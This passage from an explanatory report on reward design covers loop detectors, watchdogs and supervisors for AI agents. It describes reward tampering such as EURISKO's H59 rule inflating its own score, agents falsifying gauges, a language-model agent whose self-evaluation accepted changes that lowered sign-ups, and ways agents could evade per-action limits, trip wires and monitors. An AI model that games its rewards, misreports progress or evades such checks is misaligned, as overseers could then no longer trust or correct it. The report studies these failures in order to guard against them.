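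Pleasure with no link to need can therefore help an agent meet its needs, at least when it encourages the agent to finish what it has started. But every ball in these experiments fed the robot or quenched its thirst. Lewis and Cañamero acknowledge that a robot with the extra surge could encounter something very pleasurable that does it little good. Their formula suggests that if a red ball gave the surge but no energy, the robot could easily go on eating until it died, because its hunger would remain, the surge would keep α high, and the ball would still be in view.

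### Hedonic loops as a way to control machines

One AI safety researcher argues that the body's regulation of needs can serve as a model for controlling machines. Hunger leads to eating, and the desire for food goes away once the person is full. Happiness and sadness also tend to drift back to a baseline, which is known as the hedonic treadmill. The researcher first concludes from these hedonic loops that an agent that only needs enough of something has less reason to seek unlimited power than one that wants as much as possible.

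A few fairly simple circuits in the hypothalamus change what an animal wants many times a day, and the animal seldom resists, even when its brain is very complex. If evolution found a way to do this, engineers might be able to build learning agents whose goals people could adjust just as easily. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy trained for one reward usually needs retraining when the reward changes. Animals seem to adapt without retraining. In a 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, rats that had learned to dislike a cue for very salty water approached it eagerly as soon as they became short of salt for the first time in their lives.

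The researcher proposes learning a separate value function for each basic reward and adding them up with adjustable weights. Suppose one path is worth 8 for food and 1 for water, and another is worth 1 for food and 6 for water. With equal weights, the first path scores higher, 9 to 7. If thirst doubles the weight on water and halves the weight on food, the second scores higher, 12.5 to 6, and the agent changes direction without learning anything new. The sums are exact only if the agent's later behaviour stays the same, so the agent may miss a better plan that serves both needs.

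One reader doubted that blending policies makes sense, since a driver who could turn left or right at a junction shouldn't steer between the two. Another replied that the brain appears to select one plan and suppress its close rivals, which would avoid the problem.

A second objection was that adjustable rewards need no special mechanism. If an agent can sense its own hunger, ordinary learning can teach it to look for food when hungry, just as it can teach an agent which slot machine to play based on a light that shows the current odds. The researcher answered that this doesn't explain the salt experiment, because the animals had never been short of salt before. Critics offered other explanations, including that the brain predicts the taste of salt and older circuits determine how rewarding that taste is. The experiment shows that animals can change goals without practice, but it doesn't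 identify the algorithm they use.

The most important objection for safety is about who controls the adjustment. One reader argued that adjustable goals are useful while people remain in charge of the agent, but that an agent with real autonomy will act on whatever goals it has. The researcher replied that humans rarely defy hunger or thirst, and that our weaker commitment to morality may be because we lack a comparable built-in drive for it. Another reader cited mathematical results showing that agents content with "good enough" can still tend to seek power, but doubted that the results apply to the trained systems people usually have in mind. The simulated animals that warm up in advance also suggest that an agent satisfied today may still have reason to secure tomorrow's supply.

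The researcher concedes that many people would probably switch off their own satiety loops if they could, to have pleasure without building up tolerance. A satiety loop can also limit only the rewards that pass through it. Olds's rats show what reward without this limit might look like, since satiety slowed their lever pressing at some electrode sites but not at others.

### Limits on how often to do something

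Homeostatic reward needs a quantity to regulate, such as fuel. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) instead tries to limit repetition directly. Hormesis is a pattern in which a little of something does good and a lot does harm, as with coffee. The paper proposes that an AI system should learn, for every action it can repeat, a limit beyond which repetition does harm.

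The model comes from a theory of emotion in which each pleasure sets off a short, strong positive process and a weaker, longer negative one. If a person repeats the action before the negative process has faded, the negative effects pile up. They must also grow faster than the positive ones, because otherwise each repetition would be worth the same at any pace. Suppose n presses of a button in an hour give n units of pleasure and an aftereffect of n²/10. The net value peaks at 2.5 with five presses, falls to zero at ten, and reaches −20 at 20.

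Henry and colleagues apply this to the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns the whole world into paperclips because nobody told it to stop. In their simulation, an office of ten people needs about one paperclip an hour. The value of making paperclips peaks at 0.9 an hour and falls to zero at about 1.5 an hour. For an office that needs a batch of five, the value peaks at five paperclips, and by 12 another one does more harm than good.

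Henry and colleagues adjusted one parameter until the peak matched the number of paperclips the office needed, so the simulation's figures show only that someone who already knows the right amount can write it as a curve. They propose that people supply curves for a set of basic actions and that the AI estimate curves for new actions from similar ones. They acknowledge that this estimation may fail for unfamiliar actions and for actions whose value depends mainly on context. They didn't train an agent to follow the limits.

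An agent might also evade limits set separately for each action. An agent limited to a certain number of paperclips could switch to binder clips and then to staples, unless the system recognises all three as the same kind of work. Impatience also weakens the limits. In the button example, an agent that counted the later aftereffect at half its size would rate ten presses as best and any number below 20 as acceptable. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that an AI might respond to the limits by favouring short-term outcomes, and they say designers should build in a priority for long-term welfare. But designers would then have to solve separately one of the problems the method was supposed to help with.

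### False gauges and competing needs

All these methods depend on an accurate measurement of the agent's condition. A planner that can falsify its own fuel gauge can cheat in much the same way as the robot that covers its camera, and how much it gains depends on how the reward module calculates reward.

If the module subtracts reward for every rise in drive, an agent that makes a full tank read empty loses 16 in the example above and regains only 16 by refilling it. The agent does better to lock the gauge at full, which earns 16 once and prevents any later loss. But it then has no reason to refuel and will eventually run out of fuel.

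If the module rewards relief and ignores the return of the need, the agent can restore the need without losing any reward. It sets the gauge to empty, takes four doses, collects a total reward of 16 and starts again. This is the same fault as the bicycle's, since the agent is rewarded for approaching its goal but not penalized for moving away. Designers can introduce it by accident, for instance by comparing the gauge only before and after each meal. Lewis and Cañamero's hormone would have the same fault if someone used it as a reward, because it responds only to improvements.

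The gauge can be wrong even if nobody tampers with it. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates from taste how much good a food will do, and they use this to explain overeating when salty, sweet or fatty food is always available. Suppose each helping tastes like a full dose but supplies only a quarter of one. The agent gets the reward for a full dose each time, although its shortfall has barely changed. By the time it is nearly full, it has collected about 52 in reward, when the actual relief warranted only about 16. Each round of going hungry and refilling then gives a net reward of about 36 instead of cancelling out.

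An agent's needs can conflict even when it measures each one accurately. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, a strong thirst makes food less rewarding. In the example, the first dose of fuel is worth 7 to a robot with no other need but only about 4.3 if it is also 4 units short of water. This helps the agent attend to its most urgent need, but the reward for the same action can then change from hour to hour in ways that are hard to follow. Yoshida and colleagues add that the best plan may temporarily worsen one quantity to correct another, as when the body runs a fever to fight an infection. A safety rule that stopped the agent whenever any need grew would interrupt such plans.

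An agent with two needs can also switch between them too often to satisfy either. Suppose Lewis and Cañamero's robot takes 20 seconds to cross from the food to the drink. Each deficit then grows by 16 per round trip. A robot that takes one bite and one sip per trip recovers only 10 of each deficit, so starting from deficits of 20 it would die in about nine minutes. With two bites and two sips, it could carry on indefinitely. Both robots walk back and forth between the same two places, so telling them apart requires a record of their deficits over several trips.

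## Detecting loops in planners and language-model agents

A detector that looked for exact repetition in the condition of those two robots, including their positions and both deficits, would flag the healthy robot and miss the dying one. The robot that takes two bites and two sips per trip eventually clears each deficit at every stop, and after that every trip is identical. The robot that takes one of each never repeats itself exactly, because its deficits are 6 points higher after every trip until it dies.

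Repetition and lack of progress are therefore separate conditions. A loop detector is a routine that checks for either one and reports that the agent is stuck if it finds it. Exact repetition is easier to define, and under some conditions it proves that a system will never stop.

### When a repeated state proves a loop

In a deterministic system, the present state determines the next one, so a system that returns to an earlier state will repeat the same sequence forever. A system with n possible states must either stop or repeat a state within n steps. A program can detect the loop without storing every state by running two copies of the system, one twice as fast as the other. If there is a loop, the fast copy eventually laps the slow one, and the two are then in the same state.

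This proof needs the complete state, which includes the agent's memory, any random-number generator and everything outside the agent that could affect it. Real agents rarely repeat a complete state. A language-model agent that keeps a log of its actions has a longer log after each one, so its complete state never recurs, even if it keeps clicking the same button. Leaving out the log makes repeats possible but weakens the proof, because the log might lead the agent to try something else on the next lap. Chance also weakens the proof, because an agent with a 10% chance of leaving a loop on each lap will eventually get out, even though it has a 12% chance of still being there after 20 laps.

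The guarantee of a repeat within n steps is also of little practical use, because a system with 300 on-off switches has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.

No test can tell, for every program with unlimited memory, whether it will run forever. The argument goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. If such a test existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the test on itself and then does the opposite of what the test predicts, so the prediction would be wrong. A detector can still work on some programs and give no answer, or a wrong one, on others, and all practical detectors are of this sort.

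### Step limits, fingerprints and measures of progress

The simplest practical rule is a step limit. It stops every endless run, but it also cuts off long tasks, and a stuck agent can waste every step up to the limit. Raising the limit does little for an agent stuck in a loop. In *CANDID*, Lee and Choi (2026) tested small language models that operate a desktop computer from screenshots by clicking and typing. When they raised the limit from 50 steps to 100, one model's success rate went from 35.3% to 35.4%, and another's fell from 27.2% to 26.1%.

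A more selective rule compares recent actions. The program computes a hash of each action's text. A hash is a short code that is always the same for identical text and almost always different for different text. The program flags an action when its hash appears for the third time in the last five steps. The table applies this rule to an imaginary agent planning a trip.

| Step | Action | Result | Times in last five steps | Flag |
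|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open settings | Menu opens | 1 | |
| 2 | Close settings | Menu closes | 1 | |
| 3 | Open settings | Menu opens | 2 | |
| 4 | Close settings | Menu closes | 2 | |
| 5 | Open settings | Menu opens | 3 | Yes, correctly |
| 6 | Check timetable download | 40% | 1 | |
| 7 | Check timetable download | 75% | 2 | |
| 8 | Check timetable download | Finished | 3 | Yes, wrongly |
| 9 | Search "cheap flights to Oslo" | Ten flights | 1 | |
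| 10 | Search "Oslo cheap flights" | Same ten flights | 1 | |
| 11 | Search "low-cost Oslo flights" | Same ten flights | 1 | |
| 12 | Search "budget flights to Oslo" | Same ten flights | 1 | No, a miss |

The rule catches the agent opening and closing the menu. It also flags the third check on the download, just as the file arrives. It misses the four searches because the agent worded each one differently, even though all four returned the same results.

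Some of these problems are easy to fix. If the program fingerprints the action and its result together, the three download checks no longer match and the menu loop still does. Fingerprinting the result alone also catches the third search. But a clock on the screen would make every screenshot different, and neither version would flag anything.

A progress measure tracks a quantity that should improve, such as the number of tests a program passes, instead of looking for repetition. The detector raises a flag if the best value so far hasn't improved for a set number of steps. The quantity can be hard to choose. Distance to the exit is an obvious choice for a robot in a maze, but if the only way out leads away from the exit for 12 steps, a detector that allows only ten steps without improvement will stop the robot even though it is on the right path.

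### A trap with two cells

In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) catalogues ways a robot can get stuck while following its own logic, and calls them neuroses. One is the perseveration loop, in which the robot repeats a short sequence of positions without getting closer to its goal.

In Howard's smallest example, a robot loops between two cells. Each cell has a fear value, and the robot always moves to the neighbouring cell with the lowest one. Cell A has a value of 0.1, and its neighbours have values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so the robot moves from A to the 0.3 cell, B. B's neighbours are A, at 0.1, and two cells at 0.4, so the robot moves back to A and repeats the cycle forever. The loop occurs because the robot looks only one step ahead and has no memory, and it doesn't depend on a reward signal or a faulty sensor.

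To detect this, Howard keeps a short list of recent positions and flags any pattern of two or three cells that lasts longer than a brief period. He adds that a small penalty for undoing the last move would break the loop. In his example, the penalty must exceed 0.3 to make returning from B to A look worse than trying a cell at 0.4. But a robot that never reverses can still walk around a block of four cells, and a detector limited to patterns of two or three would miss that loop.

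Three conditions account for most of the neuroses in the catalogue: nearly tied plans, frequent replanning without commitment, and either a limited view or drifting preferences. One remedy is to make the robot follow a plan for several steps before it reconsiders. Another is to let it switch only when the new plan is better by some margin. If the planner scores two routes at about 10 each and the scores wobble by 0.2, a margin of 0.5 stops the switching, and the robot loses at most about 0.5 by keeping its first choice.

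Some of these faults barely show up in a log of actions. In what Howard calls plan churn, the robot keeps rewriting the first few steps of its plan. A detector can measure this as the fraction of steps that change from one plan to the next. In paralysis, the robot keeps planning but doesn't move. A hash rule would have no actions to compare, so the detector has to measure the ratio of planning to movement.

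### Getting a stuck agent to do something else

The desktop agents that Lee and Choi tested often got stuck in loops. Two of their three models repeated the previous action exactly in about 30% of steps. Their detector compares each proposed action with the last five and looks for a third repetition. Clicks match if they land close together, while typed text has to match exactly. The detector also looks for repeating patterns of two to four actions. Because these rules sometimes flag useful repetition, the detector then asks the language model to look at the screen and confirm that the agent is stuck.

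If the model confirms the loop, CANDID generates four possible next actions, discards those that match the loop and has the model choose from the rest. Lee and Choi compared this with a "Loop Breaker" adapted from an earlier system, which also has the model check whether it is stuck but then only adds a warning to its next prompt. After such a warning, the agent repeated the exact same action 61.5% of the time.

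| Method, Qwen3-VL-30B with 50 steps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 35.3% |
| Loop Breaker | 37.0% |
| CANDID | 38.8% |

CANDID's figure includes a second component, which checks whether the agent declares a task finished too early. With only the loop component, the success rate of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, rose from 32.8% to 34.8%. When Lee and Choi lowered the threshold from three repetitions to two, the rate was 33.0%, almost the same as without the component. They suggest that the more sensitive detector interrupted useful repetition, like the download checks in the trip example.

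With both components, CANDID increased the average time per task by 10%, from 359 to 396 seconds, and used 19% more prompt tokens. Both the overhead and the benefit are modest. In an analysis of individual tasks, the agent still failed 158 of the 192 in which loop recovery started. Many of these were probably hard tasks that it would have failed anyway. All the models were small enough to run locally, and a warning may work better on a larger one.

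*Fat-Cat* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns the checking to a separate agent called the Watcher, which compares the result of each step with what the plan required and rejects the step if they don't match. If the same error occurs three times, the system has to make a new plan. The paper's formula requires three identical errors in a row, but its pseudocode counts every earlier error of the same broad type, so three unrelated coding mistakes spread over a long task would force a new plan.

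Without the Watcher, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 79.5% on questions that combine facts from several documents, and from 96.0% to 88.0% on short programming problems. The two tests may have used different models, since 86.0% matches the system's main result with GPT-4o and 96.0% is closer to its result with Kimi-k2. Yang and colleagues didn't test the three-error rule separately, so the drops could come entirely from losing the ordinary checks. The Watcher adds about 10% to the running time. It also wrongly rejects some good results, which accounts for 9.7% of the system's remaining errors.

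A rule that counts errors can't detect a self-stimulating loop, because every press of a reward button succeeds. CANDID's rules could flag the repeated presses, but CANDID's next step is to ask the agent's own model whether the agent is making progress.

### When every cycle looks like an improvement

An agent can also stall without repeating anything. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, use the term "progress mirage" for cases where an agent's log shows steady improvement while the actual results stay flat or get worse. They tested whether the mirage depends on the information available to the evaluator.

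A language-model agent edited the sign-up pages of a web application, with the goal of getting more visitors to sign up. Each run had six cycles. In each cycle the agent proposed a change, and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes went live, and the system undid rejected ones. The agent, its tools and the task were the same in every run. Park and Choi varied only the evaluator and the feedback it gave:

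- The self-report evaluator accepted any change that the agent made and explained.
- The judge, a stronger language model, read the full pages, the exact edits and its own past verdicts. Its instructions were to reject by default, and they warned that decorative additions could drive visitors away.
- The outside evaluator accepted a change only if sign-ups rose.

A program simulated the visitors, calculating the chance of a sign-up from four features of the pages: whether they had a clear button inviting people to join, their size, the number of steps needed to sign up and the amount of text. It used the same random numbers throughout a run, so luck couldn't make a good change look bad. The program ran on a separate network, and Park and Choi checked before every run that the agent couldn't reach it. The agent could therefore raise the count only by changing the pages.

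Each evaluator had three runs, totaling 18 cycles. In every group, 8 of the 18 changes increased sign-ups. The sign-up figures are averages over the three runs, and the starting average was 33.3.

| Evaluator | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes accepted | Sign-ups at best point | Sign-ups at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
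| Outside measurement | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed in all 54 cycles that its change would help, so its claims carried no information. In one run with the self-report evaluator, the agent's first three changes removed unnecessary steps and made the landing page clearer, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. The agent then added praise from users, an email box and a named testimonial. Each of these lowered the count, which ended at 91, but the evaluator accepted all three. No two of the six changes were the same, so the hash rule would have flagged nothing. A progress measure based on accepted changes would have shown an improvement in every cycle.

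The judge did better than the self-report evaluator, although Park and Choi write in their discussion that the two were effectively the same. It blocked six of the ten unhelpful changes, but also three of the eight helpful ones. In one cycle it approved a new banner and a list of benefits because they seemed to make signing up easier, and sign-ups fell by 23. The judge could measure the length of the text or the size of the page, but not how much either mattered to these visitors.

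Park and Choi then checked whether the judge was weak. They gave the agent a second task with five requirements that anyone could verify by reading the files, such as a form with an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text. The same judge accepted every change that met more of the requirements and rejected the rest. With the self-report evaluator, half of the accepted changes still achieved nothing.

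The outside evaluator also told the agent how many sign-ups each version had produced, which might have helped it choose better changes. Park and Choi ran three more trials in which the agent learned only whether each change had passed. Sign-ups ended at 110.0 on average, close to the 113.0 with full feedback. Most of the benefit seems to come from keeping bad changes off the live site, though three runs are too few to rule out that the sign-up counts helped a little.

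The outside evaluator used the same count that defined which changes were helpful, so its perfect record on unhelpful changes is not a finding. The informative results are that the judge made errors on the first task and none on the second. Both results depend on a simulator that penalises long text and large pages, and different visitors could have made the gap larger or smaller. The study also used only one agent model and one judge, so it doesn't rule out a better judge, such as one that had seen the results of many earlier changes to similar sites.

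Real sign-ups would also be noisier than simulated ones. An evaluator that accepted any increase would accept about half of the changes that had no effect, because sign-ups would appear to rise by chance.

An outside measure can also be flawed. When the agent removed the email confirmation step, the sign-up count rose by 7. The judge reasonably objected that the change would only add unverified sign-ups, and rejected it. The outside evaluator would have accepted it because the count, like the racing boat's score as it circled the lagoon, can rise without progress toward the intended goal.

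Park and Choi began the study after watching a similar agent run a real web service for 61 cycles over about six weeks. The agent judged each cycle of its own work by whether it had produced a new way of analysing the problem. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat. At times the agent recognised that nothing was changing, but it could count that observation as new analysis and carry on. After the operators brought in an outside evaluator that looked at results, the agent turned from analysis to releasing changes in the next cycles. This was a single case without a control, so something else could have caused the shift.

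### What a detector should read

An agent that stimulates its own reward is in much the same position as the agent with the self-report evaluator. If it presses a button that gives a reward of 1 every time, its reward record looks perfect, and a progress measure based on reward will never detect the loop. The same is true of a language model trained on its own grades once it has learned to give itself full marks. The detector has to use a signal that the agent's reward doesn't depend on and that the agent can't alter. For the cleaning robot, a person could check the floor once a week and keep the results out of the robot's reward.

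Keeping the detector's results from the agent matters because an agent that learns from them can learn to satisfy the detector. Park and Choi acknowledge that over a long enough run their agent could have worked out the simulator's formula from the sign-up figures it received. With only a yes or no after each change, it would learn far more slowly. If a designer used the outside measure as the reward, the agent would again have reason to influence the measure.

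### Loops that no repetition test will catch

A self-stimulating agent doesn't have to repeat its actions. Suppose the agent with the button presses it by hand, then with a stick, then by throwing a ball, and then pays someone else to press it. Each action has a different fingerprint, but they all produce the same stimulus. An agent that secures its delusion box against intruders would be even harder to detect, because guarding the box could involve a lot of varied and competent work. Even a test that compares what the agent sees misses the curious agent in front of the random television, because the screen seldom shows the same thing for long.

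A detector could instead look for repetition in the source of the reward. If the reward module logs which event triggered each reward, the detector can calculate the share of the total that comes from the largest source. All four ways of pressing the button would then count as one source. This test also has weaknesses. A robot that actually mops floors also gets nearly all its reward from one source, and a robot with a photograph over its camera would produce a log full of clean floors.

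Slow loops can also go undetected. Lee and Choi note that their detector may miss long or irregular cycles. An office assistant that reorganises the same folders every Monday might take hundreds of different actions before repeating the first, so a window of five actions would show nothing unusual. A window covering several weeks would catch the loop, but it would also flag every useful weekly task.

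In such cases the remaining option is to check whether the assigned work is getting done, which means deciding how long to wait. In the web service that Park and Choi observed, each cycle began by counting the days since the results had last changed. After a set number of days without change, the evaluator stopped accepting cycles that produced only analysis. They concede that this can block necessary groundwork. Suppose a legitimate project has a 25% chance each day of producing its first visible result. An alarm after four days without one would interrupt 32% of legitimate projects. Waiting ten days would cut that to about 6%, but would give an agent six more days to stimulate its own reward.

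## Watchdogs, from EURISKO's protected code to supervisory modules

An alarm on the tenth day is useful only if something, such as a watchdog, then stops the agent. But an agent that can change its own reward may also be able to change the watchdog. Douglas Lenat encountered this problem with EURISKO in the early 1980s.

### A rule that entered its own name

Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that looked for new concepts and new rules of thumb, which he called heuristics. The program's best-known success was in a space-war game, where fleets it helped design won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Every rule had a Worth, a number up to 1,000 that recorded how useful the rule had been. Other things being equal, the program preferred rules with a higher Worth.

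H59, one of the first rules EURISKO created, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat at first couldn't see what it did so well. He eventually found that whenever the program made a highly valued conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

H59 had in effect tampered with its reward by changing the information that determined its Worth, without discovering anything. No planner chose this, but EURISKO kept producing variations on its rules and favoured those that scored well, so a rule that raised its own score was bound to do well if it ever appeared. A higher Worth then gave it more chances to run.

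Lenat found this sort of fault particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he wrote. He settled on a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify. Protecting the formula for Worth would not have been enough, because H59 changed a record, not the formula. The protected code would also have to control which rules could add a name to the list.

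A simpler check could catch some of EURISKO's other problems. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that mutant rules sometimes appeared that did little except trigger themselves again, which put the program in an infinite loop. The program recorded how long each of its functions usually took and how much that varied, so it could detect when one had been running unusually long. That check would have missed H59, because H59 finished running instead of looping.

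Another rule declared that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted. EURISKO happened to pick that rule as one of the first to delete, and the problem disappeared. This was lucky, because in a random order the rule would on average have removed half of the others before itself.

Marvin Minsky argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that if people could control their own pleasure systems, they could have the pleasure of success without accomplishing anything, and that this would be the end of everything. He thought minds need limits on how far they can inspect and change themselves. People can reverse an ordinary change of mind if it turns out badly, but if they change the ideals by which they judge the result, they may have no reason to go back.

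Minsky's claim is an argument about how minds must work, not an experimental result. It assumes that a mind with such control would use it, which Byrnes's planner might not do. But Minsky's remedy is much the same as Lenat's, which is to put the part that evaluates success out of reach of the part that pursues it.

### How a watchdog timer works

Engineers have long had a standard device for restarting a machine that has frozen when nobody is there to do it. The watchdog timer is a counter, usually built into the hardware, and it works like this:

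1. The counter starts at, say, two seconds and counts down.
2. The main program sends the timer a signal each time it completes a cycle of work, perhaps every half second, and the signal sets the counter back to two seconds.
3. If the program freezes, the signals stop and the counter reaches zero.
4. The timer then resets the processor, and the program starts again from a known state.

A good watchdog timer has its own clock. If it shared the processor's clock and that clock stopped, the countdown would stop too, and the timer would never reset the processor. On many chips, software can't switch the timer off once it has started.

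The timer detects only a missing signal, so it would not catch an agent that keeps pressing its reward button, because that agent still completes every cycle and sends the signal on time.

A windowed timer also resets the processor if a signal arrives too early, which catches a program stuck in a very short loop that includes the signal. Engineers can also withhold the signal until every part of the program has checked in. Neither refinement helps here, because pressing the button takes a normal amount of time and every part of the agent works properly.

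It would help to change what the signal means. If the cleaning robot's counter lasted two days and only a satisfactory inspection of the floor could reset it, the counter would run out only when no inspection had found the floor clean for two days, which is much closer to what the designer wants to know.

### What the watchdog needs besides a timer

Like a loop detector, the watchdog needs a measure independent of the robot's reward. The inspection can take little effort. If a person checks one of the room's four corners each day, chosen at random, a robot that always neglects one corner has a 75% chance of passing on any given day, but only about a 6% chance of passing ten days in a row.

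The watchdog should also be able to stop the agent's actions even when the planner would continue them. A warning leaves the decision to the agent, and Lee and Choi's desktop agents usually carried on as before after receiving one.

The agent then needs a safe way to stop. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues point out that suddenly ceasing to act may itself have a large effect, for instance when a robot is carrying a heavy box. The cleaning robot might need a short fixed routine, separate from its planner, that sets down whatever it is holding and drives it back to its dock. A software agent might need to finish or cancel any half-made change and return to a saved version.

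Finally, the planner must not be able to change the watchdog's code, its measurements or its power supply. Separate hardware helps, though it may not be enough for very capable agents. EURISKO shows that the records the watchdog reads must be protected too. Protecting the formula for Worth would not stop a heuristic from raising its own Worth by changing the records the formula used.

### Trip wires

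*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives two relevant proposals, the simpler of which is the trip wire. Designers deliberately leave a plausible vulnerability that the agent could exploit but wouldn't if its values were correct, and they monitor it. If the agent exploits it, the system alerts them and stops the agent at once.

Amodei and colleagues also observe that once an agent finds an easy way to get high reward, it won't be inclined to stop. This makes trip wires less reliable, because an agent that finds a real shortcut first may never reach one. Suppose a system has 15 real shortcuts and 5 trip wires, all equally easy to find. An agent that settles on the first one it finds has a 25% chance of hitting a trip wire. To raise that to 75%, the designers would need 45 trip wires. They could do better by making trip wires easier to find than real shortcuts, but they would need to know what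 the real ones look like.

A single alarm can also mislead, because learning agents try things at random and may touch a trip wire without having learned to seek what is behind it. The designers would learn more from whether the agent goes back, but they would have to let it continue to find out. A trip wire that gave real reward would also teach the agent the habit it was meant to detect, so the agent should be stopped before it receives the reward.

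Amodei and colleagues say that trip wires don't solve reward hacking on their own but may reduce the risk or at least help with diagnosis. They add that a capable enough agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it while doing harm elsewhere. A trip wire that hasn't been triggered is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe, and that evidence weakens as agents become more capable.

### A reward function that investigates

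Amodei and colleagues also suggest making the reward function an agent, because a fixed piece of code can't respond when the first agent searches it for weaknesses. The reward agent could explore the environment and look for situations that the first agent rates highly but a person would rate poorly. With the cleaning robot, it might go and check the floor whenever the robot's camera showed an unusually clean one.

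They compare this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, so that each improves by competing with the other. They warn that the reward agent would have to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks. That condition is demanding, and a designer who could build a checker that reliably understood clean floors better than the robot did might prefer to let it control the robot.

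An agent that checks rewards has its own objective, which it can also exploit. If it earns 1 point for every bad case it flags and loses nothing for false alarms, its best policy is to flag everything. If it loses 1 point for each false alarm and 2% of cases are bad, flagging everything loses it an average of 0.96 points per case. But it would still earn more from a robot that misbehaves often, which gives it an incentive to let the misbehaviour continue. Rewarding it for accurate verdicts on a fixed set of cases that people have already labelled would remove that incentive, though the cases would soon go out of date.

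A related approach that takes less work is to combine several rewards. If the camera gives the floor a score of 1 and a separate dirt sensor gives it 0.2, the average is 0.6, while a rule that takes the lowest score gives 0.2. Under the lowest-score rule, the robot gains nothing by fooling only the camera. Amodei and colleagues caution that some bad behaviour may affect all the rewards at once. A sheet over the whole floor, for example, could raise the scores from both the camera and the sensor.

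### Agents that monitor themselves

Some researchers have tried to build the monitor into the agent. In 2005, Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis proposed a "metacognitive loop" to make AI systems less brittle when conditions change. The agent forms expectations, and when something violates them, it notes the anomaly, assesses what went wrong and chooses a response, such as relearning the task or asking for help. With colleagues, they tested the idea by having learning agents collect rewards in a small grid world and then changing the rewards. After large changes, agents that monitored their expectations generally recovered better than ordinary learners.

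A monitor that compares expectations with outcomes has almost nothing to detect in a self-stimulating agent, because the agent expects the button to give 1 and it does. Detection is most likely at the start, when the reward is still higher than expected, provided that the designer treats better-than-expected outcomes as anomalies too. If each press moves the agent's expectation a tenth of the way to the actual reward, less than 10% of the surprise is left after 22 presses. To detect anything later, the agent would need an expectation about the world, for example that the floor should be cleaner at noon than at nine, and a reliable way to check it.

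Muraven (2017), in *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation*, suggests a mechanism that needs no detection. To concentrate on one goal, an agent has to suppress its others. Muraven proposes that this suppression should weaken the longer it lasts, even if the current goal is pleasant and progress is good, so that another goal eventually takes over. He calls this goal fatigue. He writes that people stop working, playing video games and even taking heroin, at least for a while.

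Suppose the button has a value of 10, cleaning has a value of 6, and each press lowers the button's value by 0.5. After the ninth press the button's value is 5.5, so the robot leaves to clean. It will return when the fatigue wears off, but some cleaning gets done. If the button's value instead starts at 1,000, the robot won't leave until after 1,989 presses, and an agent that can set its own reward could always set it high enough to overcome a fixed rate of fatigue. The fatigue would have to depend on time alone, regardless of the size of the reward.

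The human evidence is also weaker than Muraven suggests. He relies on research reporting that self-control wears out with use. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues reported trying to reproduce one such result in 23 laboratories and finding almost no effect. An engineer could build goal fatigue whether or not people have it, but could no longer assume that the design had already worked in human evolution.

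### An interrupt that doesn't wait for the agent's judgement

The monitor in Anderson and Perlis and the fatigue in Muraven are both parts of the agent they restrain. Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that a monitor that works by reasoning can't be relied on to stop a failing system. A monitor that concludes "my processing is compromised, so I should halt" depends on the same processing that may be compromised. Checking it would require a second monitor, which would need a third to check it, and so on.

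Sarma concludes that the signal to stop must be a direct interrupt from outside the reasoning it governs. The crossing of a boundary must trigger the interrupt, not a comparison of expected rewards, and the interrupt must halt the process rather than adjust its settings. Sarma compares it to a hand pulling back from a hot stove before the person has thought about it. Sarma also compares it to a watchdog timer, but wants the interrupt in a genuine agent to be part of the agent's own design.

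The paper is about whether language models can be governed by norms, such as a duty not to assert what they lack evidence for. It reports no experiment and doesn't discuss reward loops, but the condition about triggers applies well to them. If stopping is just another option for the planner to score, a planner that controls its own reward will give it a low score. A penalty for continuing doesn't change this if the agent can set its reward higher than the penalty.

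The rest of the argument is too strict. Sarma gives the example of an autopilot that receives contradictory instrument readings and carries on, while a human pilot would stop. Real autopilots can disconnect when their readings disagree, as the one on Air France flight 447 did in 2009 when ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The comparison that triggers the disconnection is a calculation, but a simple one that doesn't depend on the autopilot's plans. A self-stimulating loop also has no equivalent of the hot stove. To detect that an agent has stopped doing useful work, some component has to compare results over hours or days and draw a conclusion. Sarma's argument suggests that this component should not be the planner.

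### What the superego agent was tested on

Watson, Amer and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*, built a supervisor of this sort for language-model agents. Their superego is a separate program that reads the agent's plan before the agent carries it out. It compares the plan with sets of rules that the user has chosen, such as a vegan diet or a company's code of conduct, each with a strictness from 1 to 5. It also applies a fixed minimum standard that no user can switch off. The superego can allow the plan, block it, suggest a change or ask the user.

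Watson and colleagues tested the superego on HarmBench and AgentHarm, two collections of harmful requests. They report that it cut harm scores by up to 98.3%, and that with Claude Sonnet 4 the system refused every request in AgentHarm's harmful set. Neither benchmark measures whether an agent with a harmless task gets stuck in a loop, so the results don't show how well a superego would deal with one.

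Pressing a button once is harmless, so a supervisor that judged each plan separately would approve the thousandth press as readily as the first. Watson and colleagues, however, intend the superego to follow long tasks, in which steps that look innocent can add up to something bad. To catch a reward loop, the superego would need a record of the agent's actions and an independent measure of their results.

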